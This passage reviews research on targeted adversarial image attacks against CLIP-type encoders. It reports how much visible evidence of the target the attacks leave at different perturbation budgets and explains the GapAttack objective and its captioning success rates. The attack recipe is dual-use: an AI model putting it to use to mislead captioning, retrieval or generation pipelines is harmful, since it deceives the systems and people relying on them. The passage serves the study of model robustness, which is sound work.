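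Before the main tests, Yang and Zhou blended photographs half and half with real pictures of the target and measured the evidence in the same way, which gave a reference level of 5.37. They then compared six encoders: ordinary CLIP, four encoders with adversarial training (TeCoA, FARE, PMG and TRADES), and SigLIP, another image-and-text encoder without adversarial training. The table shows the results at 64/255, with 300 image-target pairs per encoder.

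| Encoder | Similarity to target description | Independent evidence | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.491 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.280 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.383 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.318 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.321 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.321 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

CLIP gave the attacked images the highest similarity scores, but the judge found little sign of the targets in them. The hardened encoders gave lower scores, yet the judge found much more evidence of the targets. Lower similarity did not always come with more evidence, since both were low for SigLIP. Similarity scores from different encoders are therefore not a sound basis for comparing attacks.

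Within each hardened encoder, images that gained more similarity also tended to gain more evidence, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. A harder search on CLIP, using 100 steps of PGD, raised similarity from the main attack's 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the evidence from 0.75 to 0.61.

No average reached the reference level of 5.37. The highest was 5.24, for TeCoA in an earlier round of the same project, where the target was among the judge's top five for 29% of images. When Yang and Zhou repeated the blending test on other photographs, the reference level was 4.65. Three averages lie between the two levels, so those cases are undecided.

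The budget matters as much as the encoder. A change of 64/255 is about a quarter of the full pixel range and easily visible. At 4/255, the evidence was between 0.08 and 0.39 for all six encoders. Under the budgets common in robustness tests, then, no attack made the target recognisable to the judge. Yang and Zhou compared released models rather than training matched ones, and could not confirm the training budget of their FARE model, so they do not attribute the differences to adversarial training alone.

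An attack can do harm even when there is little independent evidence of the target in the altered image. A system that ranks pictures by CLIP's similarity will still rank the altered picture highly, even if a ResNet-50 does not classify it as the target. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reported that matching an image to an unrelated target causes errors in tasks that the attacker did not know about. According to Yang and Zhou, an independent classifier recognised the target in none of that work's altered images, but in 64% of the pictures that an image generator made from those images' embeddings. The generator used only the embeddings, which represented the target although the pixels did not show it.

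### Close to the target, but in the wrong region

High similarity to the target does not determine what later parts of a system will do with an embedding. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) attributes this partly to a known feature of CLIP, which places image embeddings and text embeddings in separate regions, even for matching pictures and captions. An attacker who steers an image towards a sentence can move its embedding out of the image region, and a captioning model may then handle it badly.

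Many different embeddings are equally similar to any one target. A cosine similarity of 0.5, for instance, allows every direction 60 degrees from it. GapAttack uses this freedom to keep the embedding near those of ordinary images. With u for the target sentence's embedding and all embeddings scaled to length 1, it maximises

cos(f(x′), u) + λ (u − f(x′)) · g

where g is a vector of length 1 that points from the average image embedding towards the average text embedding. Since u is fixed, the second term rewards an image embedding that stays on the image side. The attacker sets λ so that attacked images lie, on average, as far along this direction as ordinary ones, which requires the encoder but no captioning model.

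Sawai and Zhou tested the attack on 350 ImageNet photographs at 32/255. They counted an attack as successful if the target was among the ten categories closest in meaning to the caption.

| Attack on CLIP | Targeted classification | Captioner trained on COCO | Captioner trained on Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 100.0% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Similarity and a random direction | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
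| GapAttack | 100.0% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

The similarity-only attack and GapAttack differ clearly in captioning but cannot be told apart in classification, because there the target only has to score higher than the other descriptions. Each figure comes from the similarity level at which that attack worked best, and that level was chosen after the results were known, so the exact gains may be somewhat inflated.

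A test on ImageBind, an encoder for images, text, sound and other inputs, avoids this problem by comparing the attacks at equal similarity. At a similarity of 0.7, GapAttack succeeded on 56% of captions and 90% of generated images, compared with 45% and 81% for the similarity-only attack. GapAttack also had the higher success rate on both tasks at the other four similarity levels reported. Raising the similarity from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the similarity-only attack's captioning success from 48% to 45%, but with 100 images, a difference that small could be due to chance.

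The captioners' training on image embeddings does not fully explain why attacks that stay on the image side succeed more often. Sawai and Zhou also tested a captioner trained on text embeddings, which should have handled the text region well. Attacks that stayed on the image side still succeeded more often than those that did not, at 72.0% against 57.4%.

The benefit also depends on the task. In image retrieval on ImageBind, GapAttack did better than the similarity-only attack at three of nine similarity levels, the same at one and worse at five. Compressing the images as JPEGs removed its average advantage in captioning, leaving both attacks at about 23%.
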